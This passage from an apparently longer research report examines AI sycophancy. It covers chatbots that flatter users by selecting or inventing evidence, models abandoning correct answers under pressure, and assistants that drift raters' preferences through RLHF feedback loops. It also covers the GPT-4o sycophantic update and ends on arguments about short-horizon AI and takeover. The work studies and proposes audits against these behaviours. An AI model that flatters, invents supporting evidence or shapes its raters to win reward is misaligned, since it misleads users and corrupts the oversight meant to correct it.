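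In the model, a statement about the world is either true or false, and the user starts at 50% confidence. In each round she voices an opinion, picking each side with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. With probability π, the chatbot flatters her by reporting whatever evidence will most increase her confidence in the opinion she voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. She assumes it always reports a random piece.

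Each message multiplies the odds she gives to the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the false side gets twelve more messages than the true one, she moves from even odds to over 99% confidence in a falsehood, which the researchers call catastrophic. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Catastrophic outcomes were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of conversations at π = 1.

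The chatbot in this model chooses the message that pleases her most in the present round, without aiming at any particular belief. A system with a discount factor of zero would behave the same way if pleasing her earned the rating. Her false conviction builds up entirely from separate messages. In the dispute about short horizons, this is the clearest demonstration that large belief changes need no long-term incentive.

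Banning lies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the chatbot always flatters, but only with true evidence. If the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support it with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If she voices the true opinion, the chatbot reports evidence against it only when both pieces point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time. At 50% confidence she voices each opinion equally often, so 40% of messages point towards the falsehood, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But that share rises with her confidence in the falsehood. Once her confidence exceeds about 71%, more than half the messages are misleading, and they move her further from the truth on average, even though everything in them is true. Three more misleading messages than accurate ones are enough to bring her past that threshold.

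The drift equation assumes a constant push, so it doesn't describe a flatterer that follows the user's current opinion and pushes harder the further she has moved. If 1% of a shift fades between interactions but each new answer adds back 2% of it, the shift grows by 1% each time. It doubles in about seventy interactions and keeps growing until she is certain.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot might be a flatterer and estimates π as she goes, and she did much better. If her picture of the chatbot is right and she starts at even odds, the rules of probability imply that she will wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. Flattery still raised the rate above that of an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values she noticed the flattery and stopped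 trusting the messages. The truthful flatterer did more damage to this informed user than the lying one, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

The model's user never forgets, so her persistence is 1, and the chatbot is her only source of evidence. The company's raters do forget things, and they also learn from newspapers and café owners. More importantly, they read answers to other people's questions rather than voicing their own opinions to the assistant. This removes the first step of each round, so the assistant can't tailor its evidence to them during the interaction. Users who rate their own conversations still go through every step of the loop.

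*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* presents a second model, which shows that individuals can become badly misled while the group's average belief stays the same. A user picks a hypothesis with probability equal to her confidence in it, and the chatbot produces examples as if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over the hypotheses she might pick, her belief afterwards equals her belief beforehand. But each individual keeps receiving examples that fit her own choice and grows more confident in it. If fifty people each start out 60% confident that most cafés break even within six months, about thirty would end up sure of it and twenty sure of the opposite, so their average confidence would still be about 60%.

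An experiment with 557 people supported part of this. They had three rounds to discover a rule about number sequences, with a chatbot supplying new sequences. The rule was that all the numbers were even. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply sequences that fitted people's narrower guesses. Its users became more confident, but only 5.9% of them found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that obeyed it.

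This kind of polarisation does less harm to a panel's combined ratings than a shared drift, because ratings from overconfident raters on opposite sides can still cancel out. It would do more harm if the company gave extra weight to raters who sounded confident.

### From ordinary people to paid raters

The subjects in these experiments were students, online participants or members of the public. None of the studies followed trained raters through months of work, so we cannot take r or d for the advice company directly from their results.

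The experiments with faces and tissue images probably transfer best to raters. Participants made long series of quick judgements with an AI's output in view and no feedback about the right answer, which is roughly how raters work. Raters also get much more exposure, at 800 comparisons a month. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, apparently without intending to. They also describe earlier work by Adam and colleagues, in which biased AI advice strongly influenced both experts and laypeople deciding how to respond to a mental health emergency. Professional status alone is therefore unlikely to protect anyone, although the second study concerns decisions made with the advice in view and doesn't show whether the influence persists.

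Rating differs from these tasks in that a rater usually sees two answers. If one is frank, it shows her what the other leaves out. How much this helps depends on how often the assistant still gives frank answers.

The studies of personal flattery don't apply well to the fifty raters, who read praise for somebody else's café. The studies are much more relevant to a company that trains on its users' thumbs-up clicks.

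The company could estimate how much of the effect persists by testing its raters just before a two-week holiday and again on their return. Each time, they would choose between pairs of equally good answers, one warm and one plain. If the raters chose the warm answer 60% of the time before the break and 55% after it, and had no preference when they were hired, about half the shift would have survived. Detecting a change of that size takes roughly 1,500 votes each time, less than a day's work for the panel. Detecting a fall from 52% to 51% would take about 39,000 votes each time, or nearly a month of comparisons both before and after the break, so the company could use this test to detect a serious drift but not a slight one.

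### What holds drift back

Forgetting is one limit on this carryover, and practice without the AI may speed it up. In the baseline trials of Glickman and Sharot, participants began with a slight bias towards calling faces sad, which disappeared as they continued on their own. If the same happens with ratings, the company could have its raters spend part of each week judging answers that people wrote.

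Outside evidence can also correct a belief, and it can work quickly. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who firmly believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that presented evidence against it. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 in a control group. A single tailored message lowered belief by about ten points relative to the control group. A belief that an AI has strengthened can presumably be corrected in the same way, though these measurements, too, came soon after the conversation.

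Suppose the company used such a correction once a month, for example by giving raters real figures on how long cafés take to break even, and each correction removed a sixth of the accumulated shift, about the proportion in the study. Even if raters forgot nothing between corrections, the shift would level off at six times what one month of answers adds. That would still be a sizeable error if each month's answers added a lot. Figures also correct factual beliefs better than tastes; for example, no statistic would show a rater that she has come to expect compliments.

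Replacing raters limits how far the shift can build up. If a share q of the panel leaves each month and the newcomers arrive without any shift, the fraction of the panel's average shift that carries over to the next month falls from r to (1 − q)r. Even if each rater's shift persists fully (r = 1), replacing five of the fifty raters a month caps the average shift at ten months' worth of pushes, and replacing twenty-five caps it at two months' worth.

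These figures depend on where the newcomers come from and who leaves. Someone who has used the assistant at home for a year may have drifted before her first day of work, and the more popular the assistant becomes, the harder it will be to find people who haven't. Companies often judge raters by how well they agree with their colleagues. If the majority has drifted, that policy removes the people who haven't, and the panel could then drift faster with turnover than without it. Frequent replacement also leaves the company with fewer experienced raters, whom it needs for questions about tax or contracts.

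An AI judge could avoid drift altogether if the company used a frozen model and gave it every comparison in a fresh context. Nothing from one interaction could then carry over to the next, so the judge's persistence would be zero, and the ten-thousandth flattering answer would affect it no more than the first.

But a frozen judge's bias doesn't change. If it overrates warm answers by 0.02 in March, it will overrate the same answers by 0.02 in December, which is the kind of constant error that Christiano's bound doesn't cover. Human raters' bias might grow, but it might also shrink if they get tired of compliments, or read about sycophancy in chatbots and become stricter.

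The absence of drift depends on keeping the judge's context clean. If a judge scores a hundred answers in one long session, the first ninety-nine are still in its context when it scores the last, and they could influence it much as exposure influences a person.

### Memory on the system's side

Many assistants now keep notes about their users, so an effect can pass from one conversation to the next even if the person has forgotten the first. The user who wanted to open a café may return in June with a question about a lease. If the assistant's notes describe her as an entrepreneur with a solid plan, its answer will build on its own earlier flattery.

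*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such records make models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about ninety each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without this history, which they supplied either as the conversations or as a short profile like those that memory features produce. Another language model judged whether the advice was overly agreeable.

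The profiles had the largest effects on three of the models, increasing excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but didn't change significantly with the profiles. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either, so memory doesn't inevitably make a model more agreeable. The increases fit what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with short descriptions of users.

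Some of the increase in agreeableness did not depend on the user, since synthetic conversations that belonged to none of the participants made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable. This is also a reason to take seriously the risk that an AI judge working through many answers in one context will be influenced by earlier answers.

Jain and colleagues separately asked participants how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The history increased the match only when the model had correctly inferred the person's politics. GPT 4.1 Mini did this at least roughly for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A longer history should make such inferences easier. A user who rates her own conversations would then see answers that fit her views better each month, and might rate them higher without having changed her mind.

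Stored context doesn't fade as human memory does. A line in a profile has a persistence of 1 until someone edits or deletes it, and 0 afterward. The company can delete the line at any time, or have raters judge answers that the assistant wrote without access to the profile. Neither step would change what the user already believes about her café. She may repeat that belief in her next message, and the assistant can then write the same note again.

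## Does retraining correct the error or copy it?

The company can replace raters whose standards have drifted and delete flattering notes from a user's profile. But by then, last month's ratings have trained the current version of the assistant, which is writing the answers that raters will compare next.

### From a rating to the next round's data

Suppose again that the raters choose the warmer of two equally good answers 52% of the time. The reward model fits these choices by scoring warmer answers about 0.08 higher, which corresponds to odds of 52 to 48. Retraining makes the April version's answers warmer. If this makes the raters fonder of warmth, they might choose the warmer answer 53% of the time, and those ratings train the May version.

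Let the bias be the number of percentage points by which the preference for warm answers exceeds a fair 50%. A simple equation describes the cycle:

next bias = a × present bias + c

Here c is the bias raters would bring to a round if the assistant had never influenced them, set at 2 points in this example. The feedback factor a is the number of points that each point of bias in one round adds to the next, through the reward model and the updated assistant. The table starts from zero bias, before the company has collected any ratings, and all its figures are illustrative.

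| Feedback factor (a) | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 6.6 | 31.9 | none |

If a is between 0 and 1, the bias levels off at c/(1 − a). At a = 0.9, raters who started with a slight preference for the warm answer end up choosing it 70% of the time. At a = 1.1, the bias reaches about 32 points after ten rounds and would pass 50 in the fourteenth. The equation has to fail before then, because nobody can choose the warm answer more than 100% of the time.

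The feedback factor can also be negative. Suppose raters tire of compliments, so that each point of bias in one round lowers the bias in the next by half a point. The bias then settles at 1.3 points, below where it started, and retraining corrects part of the error even though no one has noticed it.

A rough estimate of *a* multiplies the effect of ratings on the assistant by the effect of the assistant on raters. If training starts from a model that gives warm and plain answers equally often, Shapira and colleagues' formula for weak training implies that each point of rating bias makes the assistant lean towards warmth by about β points, where β is the strength of training. In Glickman and Sharot's study, an image-recognition program leaned 15 points towards calling faces sad, and people's own answers moved by about 6 points, or 0.4 for each point of the program's lean. So *a* is about 0.4β,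 which exceeds 1 when β is above 2.5. Because judging faces differs from rating advice, and the estimate assumes that the raters' shift lasts until the next round, it shows only that *a* could plausibly be above or below 1.

The company could measure *a* more directly. It would train one assistant on the unaltered March ratings and a second on a copy altered so that warm answers win 20 points more often. Each half of the panel would work with a different assistant during April. If the gap between the halves' preferences for warmth then grew by 10 points, *a* would be 0.5. Detecting a change that large takes about 800 votes from each half before April and another 800 from each half after.

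Old comparisons also carry bias forward, but they can't make it grow by themselves. Suppose half of each round's training data comes from earlier rounds, and fresh ratings always have a bias of 2 points. Each round, the dataset's bias becomes 0.5 × its previous bias + 1, which settles at 2 points. It can rise above 2 points only if the assistant makes fresh ratings more biased.

Old records slow recovery. If the company hired perfectly fair raters, the bias in this dataset would halve each round, whereas training only on fresh ratings would remove it at once. Recovery is slower still if the company keeps every record it has collected. After ten biased rounds, it would need ten fair rounds of the same size to halve the average bias.

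### Models that change their own data

Machine learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, prediction that changes the outcome it tries to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default. The bank charges her a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes her more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the data partly reflect the model's earlier predictions.

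Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after the bank deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining repeatedly chooses the model that best fits the data produced by the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is a stable point if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the data that it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

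ε < γ/β

These letters follow their notation and don't refer to the discount factor or the strength of training. The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have, so a high γ means the best fit is sharply defined. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. This ratio plays the same role as a, and the condition requires it to be below 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example whose stable point has the form c/(1 − a), with a = εβ/γ and c = β/γ. In that example, gradual retraining moves further and further from the stable point when ε exceeds γ/β.

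Retraining can also oscillate. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although always forecasting one half would give a lower average loss. Similarly, a panel that disliked any style it had just seen too often could push the company back and forth between gushing and bluntness.

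The convergence theorem doesn't directly cover the company's assistant because it requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing. Their condition is still a useful guide to what matters, which is how strongly the data respond to the model.

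Convergence isn't necessarily success, as a simplified version of their coin example shows. The coin would land heads 60% of the time if nobody forecast it, but each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the chance of heads. A forecaster who starts at 60% sees 63% heads, raises the forecast to 63%, then sees 63.9%, and so on until the forecast matches the results at about 64.3%. Testing that forecast against new tosses would reveal no error, because the forecast affects those tosses too.

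The company could reach a stable point of this kind at a = 0.9. Its raters would choose the warm answer 70% of the time, its reward model would predict exactly 70%, and further retraining would change nothing. Accurate predictions and steady ratings would make the system look healthy, even though the bias would be ten times as large as in the first round.

A stable model can be bad even by the standard that training uses. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest loss, once each model's effect on the data is counted. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears her ideas confirmed and can't tell whether they are reasonable anywhere else.

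Perdomo and colleagues have a more encouraging result for weak feedback. Under their assumptions, the distance between a stable model and the model with the lowest loss is at most proportional to ε, so retraining ends up near the best model if the data barely respond to it. But a reward model's loss measures how well it predicts ratings, so the model with the lowest loss could be one that perfectly predicts biased ratings.

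### Labels from outside the loop

The loop weakens if some of the data comes from a source the assistant can't affect. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse the case where the model doesn't affect a share α of the data and the rest responds to it. They prove that the factor governing convergence shrinks from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ.

For the company, suppose that outside labellers supply a share α of each round's labels and are perfectly fair. The bias of the whole dataset then follows

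next bias = (1 − α) × (a × present bias + c)

With c = 2 as before, the limits are:

| Outside share (α) | Limit if a = 0.9 | Limit if a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | none |
| 10% | 9.5 | beyond the scale |
| 20% | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A tenth of the labels is enough to halve the bias at a = 0.9. At a = 1.1, it brings the feedback factor below 1, to 0.99, but the bias would still climb past 50 points after about three years of monthly rounds.

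Outside labellers can be useful even if they are biased. If they like compliments as much as the company's raters originally did, with a constant bias of 2 points, a 20% share lowers the limit from 20 to 7.1 at a = 0.9. They help mainly because the assistant can't change their taste. Lee and Zrnic also warn that outside data can shift for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If it changes quickly, each retrained model fits conditions that have already changed, and a large outside share can then increase the error.

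*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* shows what repeated retraining can do when every label comes from an unaffected source. The researchers put a small language model through four retraining rounds, each with fresh pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. Instead of human raters, they used a fixed reward model with seven billion parameters, much larger than the reward models they trained. They treated its scores as the truth and called them gold scores.

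In the first round, optimizing the language model too hard against the small reward model drove the language model's gold score below zero. By the fourth round, every method of combining the data across rounds kept the gold score positive under equally hard optimization. By then, the small reward models agreed more closely with the large one. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

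So retraining does correct errors that the reward model introduces, as long as the labels stay sound. But the experiment was designed so that nothing the language model wrote could change the labeller. The labeller's preferences also defined what counted as correct. If it had overrated flattery, the experiment would have recorded a more flattering language model as an improvement. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that raters who have drifted would correct the assistant that made them drift.

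The researchers got the best results by training each reward model on all the data collected so far, because a larger dataset left fewer errors to exploit. But if raters were biased in the past, their bias also fades most slowly when a company keeps all the data. A company that follows the researchers' advice should at least record who provided each label and when, so that it can later drop the ones it no longer trusts.

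The researchers also varied which model each round of training started from. Restarting from the same early model each time was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest version, the language model over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. The labels were still correct, but the model's answers had become less varied. Starting from a blend of the old and new versions worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

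Continuing from the latest version is riskier still when raters are biased, even if their bias never grows. Suppose the company's raters always prefer the warm answer 52% of the time, and the company penalises the assistant only for straying from last month's version. At a training strength of 1, each round adds 0.08 to the log-odds of a warm answer. An assistant that starts with an even split gives the warm answer 72% of the time after a year of monthly rounds, and 95% after three years, because the company has added the raters' small preference 36 times. If the company restarted from the same early model each month, the share would stay at 52%.

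### Is preference data the cause?

A feedback loop through the ratings can do harm only if training on preference data makes systems more sycophantic. The evidence is mixed, and two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about the same language model, OLMo 3. Its developers released the training data and the versions saved after each stage, so outsiders can check when in training a behaviour appears.

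In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often the seven-billion-parameter version abandons a correct answer. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a short reply such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

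The training set of about 260,000 preference pairs looked harmless. Only eleven pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed the model giving in to a false correction. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. According to Shapira and colleagues, a preference for agreement in the data produces sycophancy, so these pairs should have made the model less sycophantic.

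Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a very small one every rejected answer. The large model was better, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on these pairs passed on both the better quality and the tendency to give in. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across fifteen pairings of writer models, the log of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

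Deleting suspicious training pairs did not reliably reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs ranked highest by a method that compares their effect inside the model with the change in its behaviour. The same method had worked well on a different unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model. Each pair seems to contribute too little to be identified.

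In this experiment the bias came from the choice of writers and involved no human raters. The company's raters usually compare two answers from the same version of its assistant. The ratio between the writers' rates is then 1 and its log is zero, so this route should add little bias. It could add more when the company compares a new version with an old one. Raters who prefer the new version for its better reasoning might also pass on its greater readiness to give in, even if they never saw it do so.

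In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy is already present before preference training begins. They tested three open models, OLMo 3, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Their three tests covered giving in on mathematical and medical questions, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

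Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, which echoed users' opinions 11.7 points more often after the stage that followed preference training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples activated it to a similar degree. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most in each model were all fine-tuning datasets. This evidence is only suggestive, because a dataset can activate a pattern without having taught it.

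For OLMo 3, the two papers disagree mainly about the size of the increase. Yang and colleagues found that the rate of giving in on questions rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, while the rate Blank and colleagues measured more than doubled. Yang and colleagues used four escalating rebuttals with arguments and citations, whereas Blank and colleagues used short challenges without evidence. A model that already gives in to strong pressure most of the time has less room to get worse, so a harsher test may hide a change that a gentler one shows. For Tülu 3, both papers found that the developers' own preference training slightly reduced the tendency to abandon correct answers.

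The results suggest that preference training does not reliably produce sycophancy, but they also show that a particular dataset can produce a lot of it. Neither paper measures the feedback factor, because both follow a single pass through training. If an assistant is already flattering when raters first see its answers, the loop could start sooner.

The earlier stages may also contain copies of other people's preferences. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data was written by large models that had already undergone preference training. A bias in one company's ratings could therefore reach another company's assistant through example answers, even if the second company collected no ratings. In a preliminary check, a public dataset of human preferences activated the sycophancy pattern less than the fine-tuning and preference data did. This is consistent with model-written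 text spreading sycophancy, though one dataset is weak evidence.

### Choosing between versions

The loop described so far does not favour an assistant for changing its raters. An outer loop would, if the company added one that compared several versions over time and kept the one with the best ratings.

The prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used in 2020 was one of two "unit tests", simple problems that reveal whether a training method rewards a learner for shifting its own future inputs. In the other, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Learners given ordinary training didn't use this trick, but large populations of learners trained with an outer loop often did.

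They then simulated a news service in which readers become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top. Readers' interests shifted even under ordinary training. Adding an outer loop that selected recommenders for accuracy made those interests shift faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. Only recommenders that were right more than about 60% of the time caused this extra shift. Less accurate ones caused less shift with the outer loop than without it, presumably because they were not yet good enough to benefit.

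As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from any change it made. The company could do something similar by rotating its raters among competing versions of the assistant. If one version softened its raters in the first week, those raters would then move to a rival version. Moving the learners greatly reduced the problem in the unit tests but failed in the news simulation, so the company would be safer not to choose versions by ratings collected after long exposure.

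Later research on performative prediction has compared learners that ignore their influence on outcomes with learners that plan for it. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) analyses forecasts that either encourage or discourage the outcome they predict. Suppose a drug would help 70% of patients, and an optimistic forecast helps a few more through the placebo effect. With a feedback strength of 0.3 in the paper's model, a forecaster who ignores this influence announces 70% and is exactly right. A forecaster who plans for it announces 85%, and the drug then helps 74.5%. The second forecast is wrong by 10.5 points but has the lower average squared error, because outcomes become easier to predict as their probability moves away from 50%.

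This supports the case for short horizons. When people move toward a prediction, a learner that looks ahead has an incentive to push them, unlike one that only fits the latest data.

The comparison reverses when a forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose a road would be clear on 70% of days, but a forecast that it will be clear attracts drivers. With the same feedback strength, a forecaster who ignores this effect announces 70%, and the road is clear on only 58% of days. A forecaster who plans for it announces about 59%, and the road is clear on 61% of days, so the forecast is more accurate and changes the traffic less. Clickbait is a similar case because it drives readers away.

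Retraining alone can't escape a bad stable point, so Miller and colleagues recommend planning for the model's influence. If a company's raters grow fonder of whatever the assistant gives them, that remedy would restore the incentive that a short horizon removes.

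## Can checks find the bias, and does correcting it help?

The company can also escape a bad stable point without an assistant that plans around its raters, by measuring the raters' bias against ratings it has better reason to trust and then correcting it. Optimists can point out that the repetition that lets a small error accumulate also makes it measurable. Nobody could tell a single slightly generous rating from an ordinary mistake, but if thousands of ratings lean the same way, their average shows it.

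### How large an audit must be

The measurement requires a reference set, a collection of items whose correct ratings someone established without the influence of the system under examination. The company mixes these items into its raters' normal work, then subtracts each item's correct rating from the raters' own. If the differences average m and scatter with a standard deviation of s, the company needs

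n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / m²

items for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level. The 1.96 sets a bar that keeps false alarms down to 5%, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for a real bias to clear the bar four times in five. With m = 0.02 and s = 0.5, n is again about 4,900.

Because the formula divides by m², the smallest biases can do the most harm before anyone detects them. Suppose the value a user loses from each answer equals the bias in its rating, and the company audits every answer. The company needs 4,900 answers to find a bias of 0.02, and by then users have lost 98 points in total. A bias of 0.002 does a tenth as much harm per answer, but the company needs about 490,000 answers, or a year's worth, to find it. By then users have lost about 980 points.

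A more serious problem arises if the reference ratings share some of the bias, because subtracting them removes the shared part from the estimated bias. The table assumes a true bias of 0.02.

| Share of the bias in the reference ratings | Bias the company measures | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 4,900 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 19,600 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 490,000 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

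At 50%, the company pays for four times as many items and still measures only half the true bias. Adding more items would only make it more confident in that wrong figure. If the company corrects its raters by 0.01, they agree perfectly with the reference set, and every later audit finds nothing wrong.

A growing bias is harder to measure than a constant one. A company that can afford 400 reference items a month could pool a year's worth to get 4,800. But if the bias rose steadily from zero to 0.04 during that year, the pooled average would be 0.02, half the raters' bias at the end of the year.

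The company also has to decide which biases to test for. If it tests its raters for twenty possible biases, such as a liking for warmth, length or confident wording, it should expect one false alarm even if the raters have none of these biases. A stricter threshold of 0.25% per test keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but each test then needs about 9,300 items.

### Where correct ratings could come from

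Questions with verifiable answers are the easiest source of test items. If a user says her loan will cost 300 a month and the contract says 340, an answer that agrees with her is wrong, however kind its wording. Such items show whether raters reward agreement with false claims. They can't show how the same raters judge advice about leaving a job or a marriage, where there is more opportunity to flatter.

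Delayed outcomes can help with some of these harder questions, because a rater's liking for compliments doesn't affect whether the café is still open a year later. But results for the March answers arrive only after twelve more retraining rounds, and they are noisy, since good plans sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes survive. They are also incomplete, because there is no café to follow up when a frank answer persuades someone not to open one, and the people who go ahead despite frank advice may be unusually determined or well funded. Randomly assigning users to a warmer or franker assistant would make the comparison fair, but the company would have to give some of them advice it suspects is worse.

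Fresh raters can judge any question within days, though they reveal only the bias that the regular raters picked up at work.

In a blinded comparison, raters see answers from the new assistant, last year's assistant and a human adviser in random order and without labels, so they can't favour the new version just because they expect it to be better. But blinding doesn't hide an answer's tone, and someone who has read thousands of the assistant's answers may recognise its tone at once. Pairs of answers that differ only in one planted sentence avoid this problem, but they test only for flaws that someone at the company thought of.

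Since these methods fail in different ways, the company can learn from their disagreements. Suppose that on loan questions, the regular raters overrate agreeable answers by 0.02 when measured against the contracts, but by only 0.01 when measured against fresh raters. This would mean the fresh raters share about half the bias. On family questions, where there are no contracts, the company could double the bias it measures against fresh raters, but it would be guessing that they share half the bias there too.

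### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is a rare case in which a developer described how its own checks missed a bias. The update added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model more sycophantic.

Before the launch, offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared material, generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against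 the good test results and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but it affected a service with 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, published on 29 April.

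This gives some support to the view that manipulation within one interaction is manageable. People noticed the problem by using the model, some of them before the launch, without having to uncover a plan that stretched over months. OpenAI also reversed the change within days.

However, the A/B test failed in the way the case for accumulation predicts. Its thumbs-up clicks came from the same kind of people, judging at the same point in the interaction, as the clicks that had helped train the model. If users overrate flattery, a more flattering model scores better on both. As a reference set, the test therefore shared nearly all of the bias, and OpenAI trusted it over testers who shared less. User feedback helped expose the problem after the launch, but neither account identifies which signal was decisive.

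The bias also arrived in one jump, which made it easier to notice than a slow drift. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 44% to 56%, a developer can detect the change with about 270 answers from each version. If the same rise is spread over twelve monthly updates of one point each, detecting the change between consecutive versions takes about 39,000 answers from each. Developers can avoid much of this problem by comparing every new version with a fixed old one, so that the small changes add up. Even then, they need someone whose own idea of flattery hasn't changed in the meantime to judge the answers.

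OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which addresses the mistake directly. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should penalise advice that users come to regret, but it creates a problem for anyone relying on short horizons. A user's satisfaction in June depends partly on what the assistant led him to believe in March, so rewarding a system for that satisfaction gives it an incentive to shape his beliefs.

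### What sycophancy tests found in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Claude 4.6 Opus hardly became more agreeable when it had information about the user, and Jain and colleagues found the same for GPT 5.1. Neither study shows that better checks caused this. The choice of test also matters, because a developer who had used only the harsher of the two OLMo 3 tests could easily have concluded that preference training had little to do with the model's sycophancy.

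Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in conversations with Claude, at a rate that would produce about four cases in a random sample of 4,900. If the rate doubled, a sample of that size would contain about eight, and the difference could easily be chance. They had a language model search far more conversations, which suits rare cases much better, but any kind of case the model tends to miss would be undercounted across the entire search.

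### Correcting what comes to light late

Suppose the company finds the bias only in September, when it learns how the cafés it praised in March are doing. It could then label the March answers as bad and train on them. In a discussion with the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, Christiano described how this kind of correction could backfire.

Barak and Edelman had argued in an essay that AI was unlikely to take over the world through superior long-term planning. They expected AI systems to be most useful over horizons that aren't too long. An AI engineer might well dominate human engineers, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, because better information processing helps less with decisions about the distant future. They therefore wanted more work on powerful systems restricted to short horizons, which could also monitor other AI systems. They acknowledged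 that training in short episodes might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they thought avoiding this would be easier than aligning a system designed to care about the long term.

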